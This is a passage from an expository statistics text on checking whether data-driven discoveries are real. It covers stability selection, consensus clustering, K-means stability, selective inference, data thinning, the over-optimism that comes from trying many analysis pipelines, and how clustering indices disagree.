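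The shuffling also removed the correlation between the six genes and the rest, which made the false features easier to reject than they often are in practice. Suppose a disease score is the sum of two genes' activity plus noise, and a blood protein closely tracks the same sum without affecting the disease. The protein adds no information about the disease once both genes are known, so selecting it counts as an error. But it correlates with the score more strongly than either gene does alone, so with enough patients the lasso will select it first in almost every half. With 1,000 features and q = 10, the formula's upper limit on the average number of false selections is 0.125, but in this example there is always at least one.

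The formula fails here because it assumes that the false features are interchangeable, so none is more likely to be selected than another. It also assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the second assumption harmless but concede that the first is stronger than one would wish.

To counter misleading correlations, they penalise each feature by a different random amount in each run. In runs where the protein is penalised heavily, the two genes can be selected instead, so the protein is selected less often. In the riboflavin test, this version ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one. Its guarantee still holds only if small groups of features are not too strongly correlated.

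Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumptions by limiting a different quantity. Their version repeatedly splits the data into two non-overlapping halves and limits the number of selected features that have a low probability of selection, whether or not those features are false. For example, suppose the lasso selects 50 of 1,000 features from each half and the threshold is 60%. Among features with below-average selection probability, the procedure then keeps on average at most a quarter as many as a single run on half the data would.

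The protein is not one of those features, because the lasso almost always selects it. Shah and Samworth argue that we can at best find the features that the underlying method tends to select. That is a sensible way to read any stability analysis.

Stability selection can also miss important features. When two features are nearly identical, the lasso may select one in some samples and the other in others, so that neither is selected often enough to reach the threshold. Allen and colleagues add that the features that pass may not correspond to any single lasso model, which some scientists would consider a disadvantage.

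### Consensus clustering

Like the ARI, consensus clustering works with pairs of items. As *Multiple kernel learning for integrative consensus clustering of omic datasets* explains, the analyst clusters many random subsamples and calculates, for each pair of items i and j,

Mᵢⱼ = (runs that put i and j in the same cluster)/(runs that include both i and j).

A value of 1 means the two items were always clustered together, and 0 means they never were. When the analyst sorts the items by cluster, stable clusters appear as solid blocks along the diagonal of the table of values.

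Allen and colleagues found such blocks for both the book chapters and the tumours, and took them as validation of four clusters of chapters and five of tumours. The table also shows which items are uncertain, such as the tumours in the two poorly separated clusters.

Blocks also appear in data without clusters. *M3C*, a paper that proposes a corrected version of the method, applied consensus clustering to simulated data of this kind. The consensus values looked more stable as the number of clusters rose from 2 to 10, and the usual score selected 10, the largest number tried. A related method, based on non-negative matrix factorisation, selected 2. One reason for the first result is that with ten clusters of similar size, any single run separates about 90% of pairs, so many of the values in the table are close to 0 whatever the data look like.

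### A stable split of featureless data

Clustering can give stable results even when the data contain no real groups. In the simplest example, described earlier, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and K-means with K = 2 divides them near 0.5. In a sample of n values, the boundary differs from 0.5 by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1/√(12n), which is 0.009 for 1,000 values.

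Two independent samples of 1,000 therefore put their boundaries about 0.01 apart on average. Only values between the two boundaries get different labels, so about 99% of the labels agree and the ARI is about 0.96. Larger samples agree even more:

| Values in each sample | Average gap between boundaries | Labels that agree | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.033 | 96.7% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 99.0% | 0.96 |
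| 10,000 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.996 |

In this example, an ARI of 0.96 shows only that the middle of the range is in about the same place in both samples, but a biologist who got that score from two sets of tumours would probably regard the two groups as confirmed.

Consensus clustering gives the same false assurance. If the analyst draws 70% subsamples from one set of 1,000 values, the boundary falls within 0.012 of its position in the full set in about 95% of the subsamples. Only about 24 values near the middle have uncertain cluster membership, and the rest form two almost perfect blocks in the consensus matrix.

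### Why K-means becomes stable for any K

The example illustrates a general theorem. Von Luxburg defines instability as the average share of items whose labels differ between two samples, after renumbering the clusters to match as well as possible. She first considers an idealised K-means that always finds the K centres with the smallest average squared distance to the data. If the population has a single best set of K centres, this algorithm's instability approaches 0 as the samples grow, whatever K is.

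The proof uses the fact that as a sample grows, its best centres approach the population's best centres. The centres from two large samples are therefore close to each other, and so are the boundaries between clusters. The proof holds even if K is not the number of real groups, or if no groups exist.

Instability persists as samples grow only when several sets of centres are equally good. If three identical clusters sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle and K = 2, there are three equally good ways to merge two of them, and K-means will merge different pairs in two samples two-thirds of the time. If one side of the triangle is slightly shorter, K-means will merge the two clusters at its ends in all large samples, and the wrong K becomes perfectly stable. Real data are rarely exactly symmetric, so for idealised K-means a large enough sample makes almost any K look right. Von Luxburg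 calls this interpretation "distressing", but she gives two reasons why stability may still help to choose K.

Instability may shrink at different rates for different numbers of clusters, K. In the table, the gap between boundaries shrinks as 1/√n, so multiplying it by √n gives about 0.33 in every row. Von Luxburg calls such a quantity the rescaled instability, and it depends on how many items lie near the boundaries. If the analyst removes all values between 0.4 and 0.6, the boundary still moves a little from sample to sample, but it crosses no values. No labels change, so the rescaled instability is 0 instead of 0.33.

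When a clustering is very unstable, its boundaries tend to run through dense regions. If the number of clusters, K, is too large, at least one boundary has to cut through a real cluster, where many items can change sides. The converse holds less reliably, because researchers have built examples of stable clusterings whose boundaries run through dense regions. These clusterings are stable because their centres vary only parallel to the boundary. Von Luxburg considers these examples artificial and expects stable boundaries to lie in sparse regions in most real data.

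Rescaled instability is hard to interpret without a baseline. On the evenly spread values, K = 3 has two boundaries that both move more than the single boundary for K = 2. With 1,000 values, about 3% of labels change for K = 3, compared with 1% for K = 2. An analyst who chose the most stable K would therefore choose 2, although the data have no groups. Von Luxburg shows that instability also rises with K for points spread evenly over a square. In *M3C*'s test, the usual consensus score instead favoured the largest K, so the direction of the error depends on how the analyst measures stability.

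The standard correction divides the instability by its value on reference data without clusters, which the analyst can make by shuffling each variable separately. For the evenly spread values, the ratio is about 1 at every K, as it should be. In von Luxburg's experience, though, such corrections often made no difference, and by 2010 nobody had compared the versions thoroughly.

### Random starts

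The other reason is that, in practice, K-means doesn't always find the best centres. It starts from centres chosen at random and can get stuck in a solution that small adjustments won't improve. This is normally a nuisance, but it can help reveal that K is too large.

Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) explained why in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*. When the data contain well-separated clusters and each receives at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they began. If K, the number of centres, is correct, each cluster has one centre and every run produces the same clusters. If K is too large, some cluster receives two centres and is split, and which cluster is split varies from run to run.

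When data with two equal clusters are clustered with K = 3, about half of the runs split the first cluster and half split the second. If each split produces two equal parts, the ARI between the two solutions is only 0.47. This instability doesn't disappear as the sample grows, because it comes from the starting positions.

Bubeck and colleagues proved this for two bell-shaped clusters in one dimension, with unlimited data. In their examples, the cluster centres must be 7 standard deviations apart for K = 2 to be stable and 14.5 apart for K = 3 to be unstable. Stability also depends on how the starting centres are chosen. Choosing K data points at random often leaves a cluster without a centre. A better method draws more candidates than it needs, discards those that attract few points, and picks starting centres that are far from one another among the remaining candidates.

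Simulations with samples of 100 points compared three ways of measuring stability: new samples with fixed starting centres, one sample with random starting centres, and new samples with random starting centres. All three found the correct number of clusters when the data had four equal clusters in two dimensions. For four clusters of unequal size, and for ten clusters in ten dimensions, both methods with random starts succeeded, but new samples alone did not clearly indicate the right number. Random starting centres therefore added information about the number of clusters in these two cases.

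Checking stability can show that the chosen number of clusters, K, is too large if the real clusters are few, compact and well separated, and the starting method puts a centre in each. Von Luxburg suggests that this works for around 10 clusters but not for around 100. If K is very large, some starting centres will be outliers and the results become unpredictable. As K approaches the number of data points, the clustering becomes stable again for trivial reasons.

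When K is too small, however, K-means can look either stable or unstable. Von Luxburg gives an example with three clusters and K = 2. If the clusters are equal in size, K-means nearly always merges the same two, so the result looks stable. If one cluster contains 60% of the data, K-means sometimes merges one pair and sometimes another, so the result looks unstable, even though K = 2 is equally wrong in both cases.

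Random starts also fail to reveal that the split of the evenly spread values is artificial. If the boundary is at b, the two centres move to b/2 and (1 + b)/2, which puts the next boundary at b/2 + 1/4. Each step halves the distance to 0.5, so a boundary that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and so on. Every start ends very close to 0.5. The argument for random starts depends on the data containing separate clusters, so it can't be used to show that they do.

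### How stable common interpretations are

These results concern K-means and the lasso under known conditions. Gan and colleagues carried out more than 250,000 runs to see how stable popular methods are on ordinary data. Their main study covers 25 public data sets, and an online dashboard extends it to 33. The number of samples ranges from 71 for riboflavin-producing bacteria to 52,397 for blog posts, and the number of features ranges from 4 measurements of iris flowers to 13,244 genes in the tumour data.

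| Interpretation | Change to the data | Repeats | Main measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most important features | Random 70% training sets | 100 | Average overlap |
| Clusters | Random 70% subsamples, or added noise | 50 | ARI |
| Low-dimensional maps | Random 70% subsamples, or added noise | 50 | ARI of clusters found on the map; overlap of each point's neighbours |

For feature importance, they used linear models such as the lasso, ridge regression and support vector machines, as well as decision trees and two methods that combine many trees. They also used permutation and Shapley importance, and several methods for neural networks. They compared about ten clustering methods, including K-means, hierarchical and spectral clustering, and nine mapping methods, including PCA, t-SNE and UMAP.

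Average overlap takes the fraction of top features that two rankings share at each depth and averages those fractions. Suppose one run ranks the features a, b, c and another ranks them b, a, d. The top features differ, so the overlap at depth 1 is 0. The top two are the same pair, which gives 1, and the top three have two features in common, which gives 2/3. The average is 0.56. For clusters, the researchers calculated the ARI on the items that two subsamples had in common.

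Feature rankings were often unstable. On DNase, a data set of DNA sequences, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Ridge regression scored 0.81 on the tumour data but 0.22 on DNase. Random forests and their permutation importance were the most stable on average, and Shapley values and the neural-network methods were the least stable. Rankings were more stable in regression than in classification.

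Clusterings were more stable than feature rankings, with K-means++ and one form of spectral clustering doing best on average. The results for maps depended on whether the researchers compared clusters or neighbours. Maps from an autoencoder, a type of neural network, gave the least stable clusters of any method but preserved each point's neighbours most consistently. No method was the most stable on every data set.

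Different methods also disagreed on the same data. In classification, the average overlap between two methods' rankings was mostly 0.2 to 0.3. Support vector machines and ridge regression gave the same prediction for about 92% of test cases, but their rankings overlapped by only 0.34 on average. In clustering, the ARI between methods was mostly around 0.5. It was 0.81 between K-means and K-means++, which minimise the same quantity and differ only in how they choose their starting centres.

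Disagreement between repeated runs of one method is more worrying than disagreement between methods, because repeated runs measure the same quantity and different methods may not.

Average overlap does not correct for chance agreement. With 13 features, as in the wine data, two random rankings have an average overlap of about 0.42 over the top ten places, while with 13,244 features it is close to 0. The stability of around 0.9 on the wine data is therefore less impressive than it looks. Chance agreement also weakens the claim that interpretations are less stable than predictions, because two classifiers that guess at random between two equally common classes agree half the time.

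The study may also have tested neural networks unfairly. For classification, Gan and colleagues trained them for only two passes through the data, and a network trained so briefly could easily rank features differently in each run. The study covers only tables of data, so it provides no direct evidence about images, text or time series. It also leaves out methods such as LIME that explain single predictions, except where the researchers could combine the explanations into one overall ranking.

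### Accuracy and stability

Gan and colleagues also asked whether more accurate models give more stable feature rankings. For each method, they fitted a line relating accuracy to ranking stability across data sets. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. After correction, every p-value was 1, so no method showed a significant association.

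They also made the reverse comparison, looking at all the methods on one data set at a time. Most of these lines were flat, but two classification and two regression data sets showed a significant association between accuracy and stability. One of the four was the riboflavin data, where the neural networks had almost no accuracy and almost no stability, which is enough to give the line a slope.

Gan and colleagues conclude that accuracy and stability are not associated, a stronger conclusion than the tests justify. With 13 data sets per task, the correlation between a method's accuracy and stability would have to be about 0.74 to remain significant after correcting for 13 methods. A corrected p-value of 1 isn't decisive, because this correction turns any original p-value above 0.077 into 1. In the regression task, the lines for all the methods appeared to slope upwards. These aren't 13 separate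 pieces of evidence, because the methods share data sets, but a moderate association would be unsurprising.

However, the tests could detect some relationships. In classification, more accurate predictions were also more stable, and this was significant for most methods and for all but two data sets. The tests would probably have detected an equally strong link between accuracy and the stability of rankings. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong link between accuracy and ranking stability in classification, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

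The practical advice to check stability separately is sound either way, since equally accurate models can rank features differently, as in the duplicated-column example.

Gan and colleagues could compare the stability of clusterings with their accuracy because the data sets came with known groups. More accurate clusterings tended to be more stable, but some inaccurate ones were stable too. On measurements of bees from nine species, single-linkage clustering had a stability of 0.993 but an ARI of only 0.47 with the true species. K-means and most forms of hierarchical clustering had a stability of about 0.8 and an accuracy of about 0.5 on the bee and iris data. For one set of breast tumours, clusters found on the maps were moderately stable but had no accuracy.

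These errors occurred even though the researchers gave every method the true number of groups and, for three types of hierarchical clustering, used the known answers to choose the most accurate distance measure. A biologist trying to discover unknown groups would not have this information.

### Repeated splits with a prediction test

Stability is weak evidence that a model suits the data. Suppose Y = X₁² + 0.3X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal features. Values of X₁ equally far above and below zero have the same effect, so Y has no linear trend in X₁. With enough data, the lasso selects X₂ in every subsample and X₁ hardly ever. This selection is very stable, but X₂ explains only about 4% of the variance in Y.

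To catch such errors, Allen and colleagues recommend combining stability with the train-test split:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Make the discovery on the training part and record it.
3. Build a model from the discovery, such as a regression on the selected features or a classifier for the clusters.
4. Measure the model's error on the test part.
5. Repeat with many random splits, then average both the discoveries and the errors.

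They hadn't seen anyone describe this combination explicitly before, but they report that it was useful in their own work. The repeated discoveries show how much the result depends on random noise, and the test errors show whether it fits the data. Averaging also makes the result less dependent on any one split.

In the example with the squared feature, the test error would be high, so the analyst would know to look further. But the analyst couldn't tell from the error that X₁ was the missing feature, and the error could also be high because the outcome is mostly unpredictable. The blood protein would pass both parts of the procedure, because the lasso selects it in every split and it predicts the disease well.

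The test is weaker for clusterings, where the error is only a disagreement with a second clustering. Suppose an analyst splits 1,000 evenly spread values into 700 for training and 300 for testing, then divides each set into two clusters. Both boundaries will fall near 0.5 every time, about 0.016 apart on average. The transferred and fresh labels will agree almost perfectly, with an ARI of about 0.94, even though the values contain no real groups.

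Repeated splitting also can't remove an error that affects the whole data set. In the earlier example of the two laboratory machines, every training part and every test part contains samples from both, and the clustering divides them by machine each time. More splits would only make the result look more certain. Measuring some of the tumours on both machines would expose the problem, because a tumour's subtype should not depend on which machine measured it.

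## Telling a discovery from chance when the data have been used twice

Scientists usually use a significance test to check whether two groups differ by more than chance. A biologist who has clustered tumours into two groups might run a t-test on each gene and report the genes that differ between them. But the t-test assumes that nobody used those genes to form the groups, and the clustering algorithm used them to make the groups as different as possible.

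*Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes, each with an average count of 5 in every cell. K-means with K = 2 still produced two clusters, and a standard test gave a small p-value for all five genes. In the simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), the usual test reported a false difference 85% to 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

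Statisticians have known about the problem since at least the 1940s, but *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) points out that a tutorial for the popular program Seurat still clusters cells and tests genes on the same data. The paper also shows that the effect on confidence intervals depends on how clear the real groups are. In its simulations, the usual 90% confidence interval for the difference between two clusters contained the true value 91% of the time when the signal was strong, but only 37% of the time when there was no signal.

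*Early-life microbiota in the LIMIT cohort*, a study of bacteria in newborns, appears to make this mistake, which can be hard to spot. The study sorted samples into five clusters, using the silhouette to choose the number. In a PERMANOVA test, the clusters then accounted for 35% of the variation, with p = 0.001, which the researchers took as confirmation. PERMANOVA shuffles the cluster labels among the samples and checks how often the shuffled labels account for as much variation as the real ones. Clusters found in the same data will nearly always pass. If an analyst splits 100 values from a single normal distribution at the middle, the two halves account for about 64% of the variance, while shuffled labels account for about 1%. This p-value is therefore not evidence that the newborns' clusters are real, though they may be.

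### Why splitting the observations doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to cluster half the observations, transfer the labels to the other half with a classifier, and run the t-test there. Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, with no groups. Clustering the training half gives the rule that values below zero belong to group 1 and values above zero to group 2. The analyst applies this rule to 100 new values, and about 50 fall in each group. The group averages are about −0.80 and 0.80, and the standard deviation within each group is about 0.60, so

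t = 1.60/√(0.60²/50 + 0.60²/50) ≈ 13.

The p-value is below 10⁻²⁰, but the rule computes each label from the same value that the t-test then compares, so group 2 must have the higher average. The analyst fixed the rule before seeing the test data, which would be enough to validate a prediction but doesn't solve this problem. Collecting more data would make the misleading p-value even smaller, since 400 test values would give a t of about 26.

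Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same failure with hierarchical clustering and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

The split does work for an outcome that the classifier never uses, such as survival in the second breast cancer cohort. An analyst could similarly cluster on half the genes and test the other half, but biologists usually want a p-value for every gene against the same clusters. Genes also tend to be correlated. A formula from Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, shows how much this matters. If the analyst splits n values from one normal population at the middle, then tests a second variable that has a correlation of ρ with the first, the typical result is

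t ≈ ρ√n/√(π/2 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 13.8 | 43.5 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 41.9 | 132 |

The bottom row is the example above, where the analyst splits and tests the same variable. In the middle rows the association is real, because cells with a lot of one gene's product tend to have more of the other's, but it isn't evidence of two kinds of cell. With 10,000 cells, which is ordinary for single-cell data, a correlation of 0.1 is enough to produce an extremely small p-value.

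### Null models

A more general approach is to find out what the method would produce if there were no groups. The analyst needs a null model, which is a recipe for simulating data without groups:

1. Choose the recipe, for example a single normal population with the same averages and variances as the real data.
2. Simulate 999 data sets from it.
3. Run the whole analysis on each one, including the choice of K, and record its score.
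4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of simulated scores at least as good as the real one)/1,000.

PERMANOVA leaves out the third step, so it compares an optimised grouping with random ones.

The test's result also depends on how realistic the null model is. Suppose 500 patients come from one normal population, with two measurements that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points form a long, thin cloud. K-means with K = 2 cuts it across the middle, and the two clusters account for about 60% of the variance, which is the score being tested. If the null model treats the measurements as independent, the simulated clouds are round, and cutting them in two accounts for only about 32%. The real score is higher than all 999 simulated ones, so p = 0.001, although the patients form a single group. The test correctly rejects the null model, but it does so because the model leaves out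 the correlation. Data simulated with a correlation of 0.9 would also score about 60%, so the real score would not stand out.

The standard correction for instability, described in the previous section, shuffles each variable separately. This destroys correlations in the same way, so it can produce the same false positive.

A similar difficulty arises in network analysis. *Inference of Microbial Interactions Using Copula Models with Mixture Margins* (2021) linked gut bacteria whose abundances were associated and found three clusters in the network. It compared the network with 1,000 random graphs that had the same number of links, and concluded that the clusters were not due to noise. The comparison is good evidence that the links are not random, but much weaker evidence that the clusters are separate communities, because the links would also be far from random if many bacteria responded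 to one gradient, such as the amount of fibre people eat.

An analyst can make the recipe more realistic by copying the real data's correlations, skew and differences between laboratories. But copying too much may reproduce the groups themselves, and then the test can't detect them.

### Selective inference

Gao, Bien and Witten test whether two clusters have different true averages, using the same data that produced the clusters. The usual p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large between two groups fixed in advance, if their true averages were equal. Gao and colleagues calculate that chance only among data sets in which the algorithm would return these same two clusters. Statisticians call this selective inference because it takes into account how the analyst selected the question.

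Each observation in their model is a true value plus normal noise with a known standard deviation σ. Considering every possible data set would be too hard, so they hold almost everything fixed and vary only the distance φ between the two cluster averages. They push the clusters together or pull them apart along the line between their centres and find the values of φ for which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. In one of their illustrations the averages are 4 apart, and the clusters survive at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is then

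p = P(distance ≥ observed distance)/P(distance in the range that gives these clusters),

where the probabilities come from the usual distribution for groups fixed in advance. If the range has an upper limit or gaps, the numerator also counts only the distances within it.

Take 100 values from one normal population with σ = 1, which K-means splits at zero into two clusters of 50 with averages 1.6 apart. The standard error is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so the usual test finds a difference of 8 standard errors. Suppose the value nearest the boundary is 0.0125 away, which is typical for a sample of this size. Moving both clusters inwards by slightly more than that carries this value across the boundary, and K-means gives it a different label. The clusters therefore survive only at distances above 1.575, or 7.875 standard errors, and

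p = P(|Z| ≥ 8)/P(|Z| ≥ 7.875) ≈ 0.37,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The overwhelming result has disappeared. If the nearest value were 0.05 from the boundary, p would be 0.02. In this example, p is almost exactly the chance that 100 values from one normal population would leave a strip this wide around the boundary empty.

The result depends heavily on σ. Suppose repeat measurements show that the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so most of the spread comes from real differences between patients. The same 100 values then give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. This is correct, because patients in the upper half do have higher true values, but all the patients still form one continuous population. A small selective p-value rules out noise as the explanation for the difference but does not show that the patients fall into separate groups.

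Analysts rarely know σ, or the full covariance matrix, which describes how all the features vary together. Estimating the noise from the spread within clusters gives too small a value, because K-means has minimised that spread. Chen and Gao found that this raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 16.1% in data from a single normal population. Estimating the noise from the whole sample gives too large a value when there are real groups, because the separation between them is counted as noise. In one simulation with real groups, the test detected 18% of the differences with this estimate and 78% with the true covariance.

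Their new test, which doesn't estimate the covariance, randomly rearranges the observations in the two clusters while keeping their overall average and sample covariance fixed. It discards any arrangement for which the algorithm returns different clusters. The p-value is based on how often the clusters in the remaining arrangements are at least as well separated as the real ones. In the same simulations, the test had a false-positive rate of 5.7% and detected 99% of the differences. It outperformed the earlier test even when that test used the true covariance, because the earlier test requires K-means to reproduce every intermediate step as well as the final clusters.

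The new test still assumes normal noise. The two clusters must also contain at least two more observations than there are features, so an analyst could not test the 761 tumours without first reducing the number of genes from 13,244. Its null hypothesis is stricter because it requires every observation in the two clusters to have the same true average, so a gradient within one cluster would make it false.

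Selective inference also leaves little information for the test when the algorithm barely favored these clusters over others. According to the 2026 review by Neufeld and colleagues, its confidence intervals can be extremely wide, and other researchers have proved that their expected width is infinite. Most versions need a new derivation for each clustering algorithm, but Chen and Gao's general version only requires rerunning the algorithm, about 10,000 times per test in their simulations. Work from 2025 and 2026 extends selective inference to convex clustering, clustering by neural networks and analyses with several steps.

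### Data thinning

Data thinning splits each measurement instead of the set of observations. Neufeld and colleagues introduced it for gene counts in 2022 under the name count splitting. Suppose a cell has a count of 12 for some gene. The analyst tosses a coin for each of the 12 molecules and puts the heads in one data set and the tails in another, perhaps 7 and 5. After doing this for every gene in every cell, the analyst clusters the first data set and runs the tests on the second. Every cell appears in both, so the cluster labels carry over to the second data set and no classifier is needed.

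The method works if the count X has a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent random events. Let λ be its mean and ε the chance of heads. The probability of a heads and b tails is

[e^(−λ) λ^(a+b)/(a+b)!] × [(a+b)!/(a! b!)] ε^a (1−ε)^b
= [e^(−ελ) (ελ)^a/a!] × [e^(−(1−ε)λ) ((1−ε)λ)^b/b!].

The second line is the product of two Poisson probabilities, one for a and one for b. The two parts are therefore independent, with means ελ and (1−ε)λ.

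If a gene's count is Poisson with a mean of 10 in every cell, and a fair coin toss assigns each molecule to heads or tails, each part has a mean of 5. Cells with 8 heads average 5 tails, and so do cells with 2 heads. Among cells with exactly 12 molecules, more heads means fewer tails, but across all cells more heads also suggests a larger total, and for Poisson counts the two effects cancel. Clustering on the heads can pick out cells that happen to have many of them, but those cells will have no more tails on average than the others, so an ordinary test on the tails has its usual false-positive rate.

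*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to the normal, gamma, binomial and negative binomial distributions, among others. The analyst splits a normally distributed measurement into two independent parts using added random noise.

Unlike selective inference, thinning lets the analyst explore the first data set freely, with any clustering method and without recording every step. However, it leaves less information for each task. A larger ε gives better clusters but leaves fewer counts for the test. The coin tosses also add randomness, so two scientists with the same data and program may find different clusters.

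### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The two effects cancel only if the variance of the count equals its mean. For any count X split by coin tosses, the covariance of the two parts is

ε(1−ε) × (variance of X − mean of X).

Gene counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Suppose a gene has a mean of 10 and a variance of 30. With a fair coin, the covariance between the two parts is 0.25 × (30 − 10) = 5 and each part has a variance of 10, so their correlation is 0.5. Cells with many heads tend to have many tails too, so clusters found in one part also differ in the part used for the test. By the formula in the table above, which is only approximate for counts, 100 identical cells would give a t of about 4, and 10,000 cells would give a t of more than 40.

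The negative binomial distribution allows for the extra variance, but thinning it requires the true value of the parameter that sets how large that extra variance is. Thinning a normal distribution requires the true variance. If the analyst uses a value that is too small, the parts are positively correlated, and if it is too large, negatively correlated.

Hivert and colleagues argue that thinning is circular, because the analyst needs the variance within each group to split the data into independent parts, but has to know the groups to calculate it. Suppose the data contain two real groups of equal size, each with a variance of 1, and their means are 4 apart, so the variance of the whole data set is 5. An analyst who doesn't know the groups will use 5, which creates a correlation of about −0.67 between the two parts within each group. If the algorithm then mistakenly splits one real group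 of 100 in two, the test will typically give a t of about −6, and the half that looked higher in the first part will look lower in the second. Using the correct variance of 1 would avoid the correlation.

Correlated genes cause a separate problem, because negative binomial thinning splits each gene's counts separately. The two parts of gene A may be independent, but the first part of gene A is still correlated with the second part of gene B. Hivert and colleagues tried the method on 454 similar white blood cells from one donor's bone marrow, using the 500 most variable genes. They expected no clusters, but after thinning they found a difference for every gene. When they clustered the cells on one gene at a time and tested only that gene, the false-positive rate was 5%. This confirms the role of correlation, but biologists want to cluster cells on many genes together.

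The 500 results may not all have been false. Genes can be correlated because some cells are more mature or more active than others, and those would be real differences within one cell type. As with σ in selective inference, the analyst has to decide how much of the variation counts as noise, and can't do so from the data alone.

The 2026 review compared the methods on blood cells that a separate laboratory technique had sorted by type. One data set contained 1,000 cells of a single type and 1,000 genes chosen for their low variability, so there should have been few differences between cells to find. Poisson and negative binomial thinning both gave too many small p-values, though fewer than the uncorrected test. Data fission, a variant that allows for dependence between the parts, did slightly better. The p-values from selective inference came reasonably close to the correct distribution,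 even though gene counts are clearly not normal. Neufeld and colleagues warn that small changes in how they built this data set made selective inference perform much worse, and that they can't be sure the cells were all alike.

The other data set contained two easily distinguished cell types, which every method recovered almost perfectly, with an ARI of at least 0.96. Of the 1,000 genes, 800 were significantly different at the 1% level under the uncorrected test, compared with between 644 and 714 under the corrected methods. For groups this distinct, the choice of correction has a modest effect on the list of genes. It matters much more when biologists split a cell type into previously unknown subtypes.

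### Trying many pipelines

Selective inference corrects for one clustering that the analyst specified. But an analyst may try several scaling methods, similarity measures and algorithms, then report the combination with the best result. If 31 such combinations each led to a valid, independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 80%.

The same thing happens to scores other than p-values. Suppose several pipelines are equally good, and their scores vary randomly around the same average. The best of five scores will be about 1.2 standard deviations above that average, and the best of 58 about 2.3. On new data, the winning pipeline's score should fall back to the average. Real pipelines share steps, which makes their scores correlated and the drop smaller.

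Ullmann, Peschel and colleagues (2023), in *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis*, measured how much scores drop on new data, using gut bacteria data from the American Gut Project. They imitated a researcher with four tasks: clustering the bacteria, finding highly connected "hub" bacteria in a network, comparing the networks of people who had and hadn't recently taken antibiotics, and clustering the people. For each task, they chose the pipeline that scored best on a discovery sample and applied it to a separate validation sample of the same size. They did this for 50 random draws of the two samples.

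| Task | Pipelines tried | Score to maximise | Average drop, 100 people | Average drop, largest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster bacteria | 58 | ARI with known bacterial families | 30.0% | 19.0% (4,000 people) |
| Find hubs | 14 | Number of hubs | 21.6% | 11.5% (4,000) |
| Compare networks | 14 | Difference between networks | 25.0% | 18.6% (500) |
| Cluster people | 31 | Silhouette | 20.0% | 7.2% (3,500) |

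Both samples came from the same project, so differences between populations can't explain the drops. Individual draws varied widely, and the score sometimes rose. When Ullmann and colleagues tried only three or five pipelines per task, the drops were generally smaller, but most remained.

A discovery can change a lot even when its score drops only a little. With samples of 4,000 people, the number of hubs fell by only 11.5% on average, but the two lists of hubs had a Jaccard index of 0.71, so about 29% of the bacteria that appeared on either list appeared on only one. With samples of 100 people, the index was 0.24. The ARI between the two samples' clusterings of bacteria was 0.36 for 100 people and 0.76 for 4,000.

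Scoring a result on a validation sample corrects for the search that produced it, as a test set does for prediction. But a result that holds up in new data can still be an arbitrary division of the data, as with the evenly spread values in the previous section.

Ullmann and colleagues recommend trying fewer methods, choosing them based on independent comparisons, and registering the analysis plan before seeing the results. When exploration is unavoidable, they ask researchers to report everything they tried. These practices constrain each team separately, but many teams analyse the same large public data sets, such as the American Gut Project. If 31 teams each try one pipeline and only the team with the best result publishes, the published score will be as inflated as if one team had tried all 31 and published the best, even though every team followed its plan.

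## Why scores for competing clusterings disagree

A team that registers its analysis plan still has to name a score for choosing between clusterings. Without known labels, analysts usually use an internal index, a score computed from the clustered data alone. A 1981 comparison already covered 30 of these indices. Allen and colleagues' second premise was that nobody agrees on how to measure the accuracy of an interpretation. Clustering is a good test of that premise because the competing scores have exact formulas.

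### What the common indices reward

For the silhouette, which appeared earlier as a measure of how well groups are separated on a map, let a be observation i's average distance to the other members of its group. Let b be its average distance to the members of another group, using whichever group makes b smallest. Then

s(i) = (b − a)/max(a, b),

and the silhouette of the clustering is the average of s(i) over all observations.

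The Calinski–Harabasz index uses sums of squares instead. W is the sum of squared distances from the observations to the centres of their own groups, and B is the rest of the total variation, which comes from differences between the groups. For n observations in K groups,

CH = [B/(K − 1)]/[W/(n − K)].

The Davies–Bouldin index measures how easy the groups in a clustering are to confuse. For each pair of groups, it adds the average distance of each group's members from their own centre and divides the sum by the distance between the two centres. It then averages each group's highest ratio, so lower values are better.

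W shrinks as K rises, even when the data contain no groups. The gap statistic corrects for this by comparing the logarithm of W with its average on artificial data without clusters. The preferred K is the one at which the value for the real data falls furthest below that average. Like the null models in the previous section, the gap statistic depends on how the analyst generates the artificial data.

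These indices disagree even on a dataset as small as 0, 2, 6, 8, 20, 22, 26 and 28. The values form two groups of four with a wide gap between them, and each group consists of two pairs.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | Calinski–Harabasz |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 2, 6, 8}, {20, 22, 26, 28} | 0.76 | 0.30 | 60 |
| {0, 2}, {6, 8}, {20, 22}, {26, 28} | 0.66 | 0.33 | 145 |

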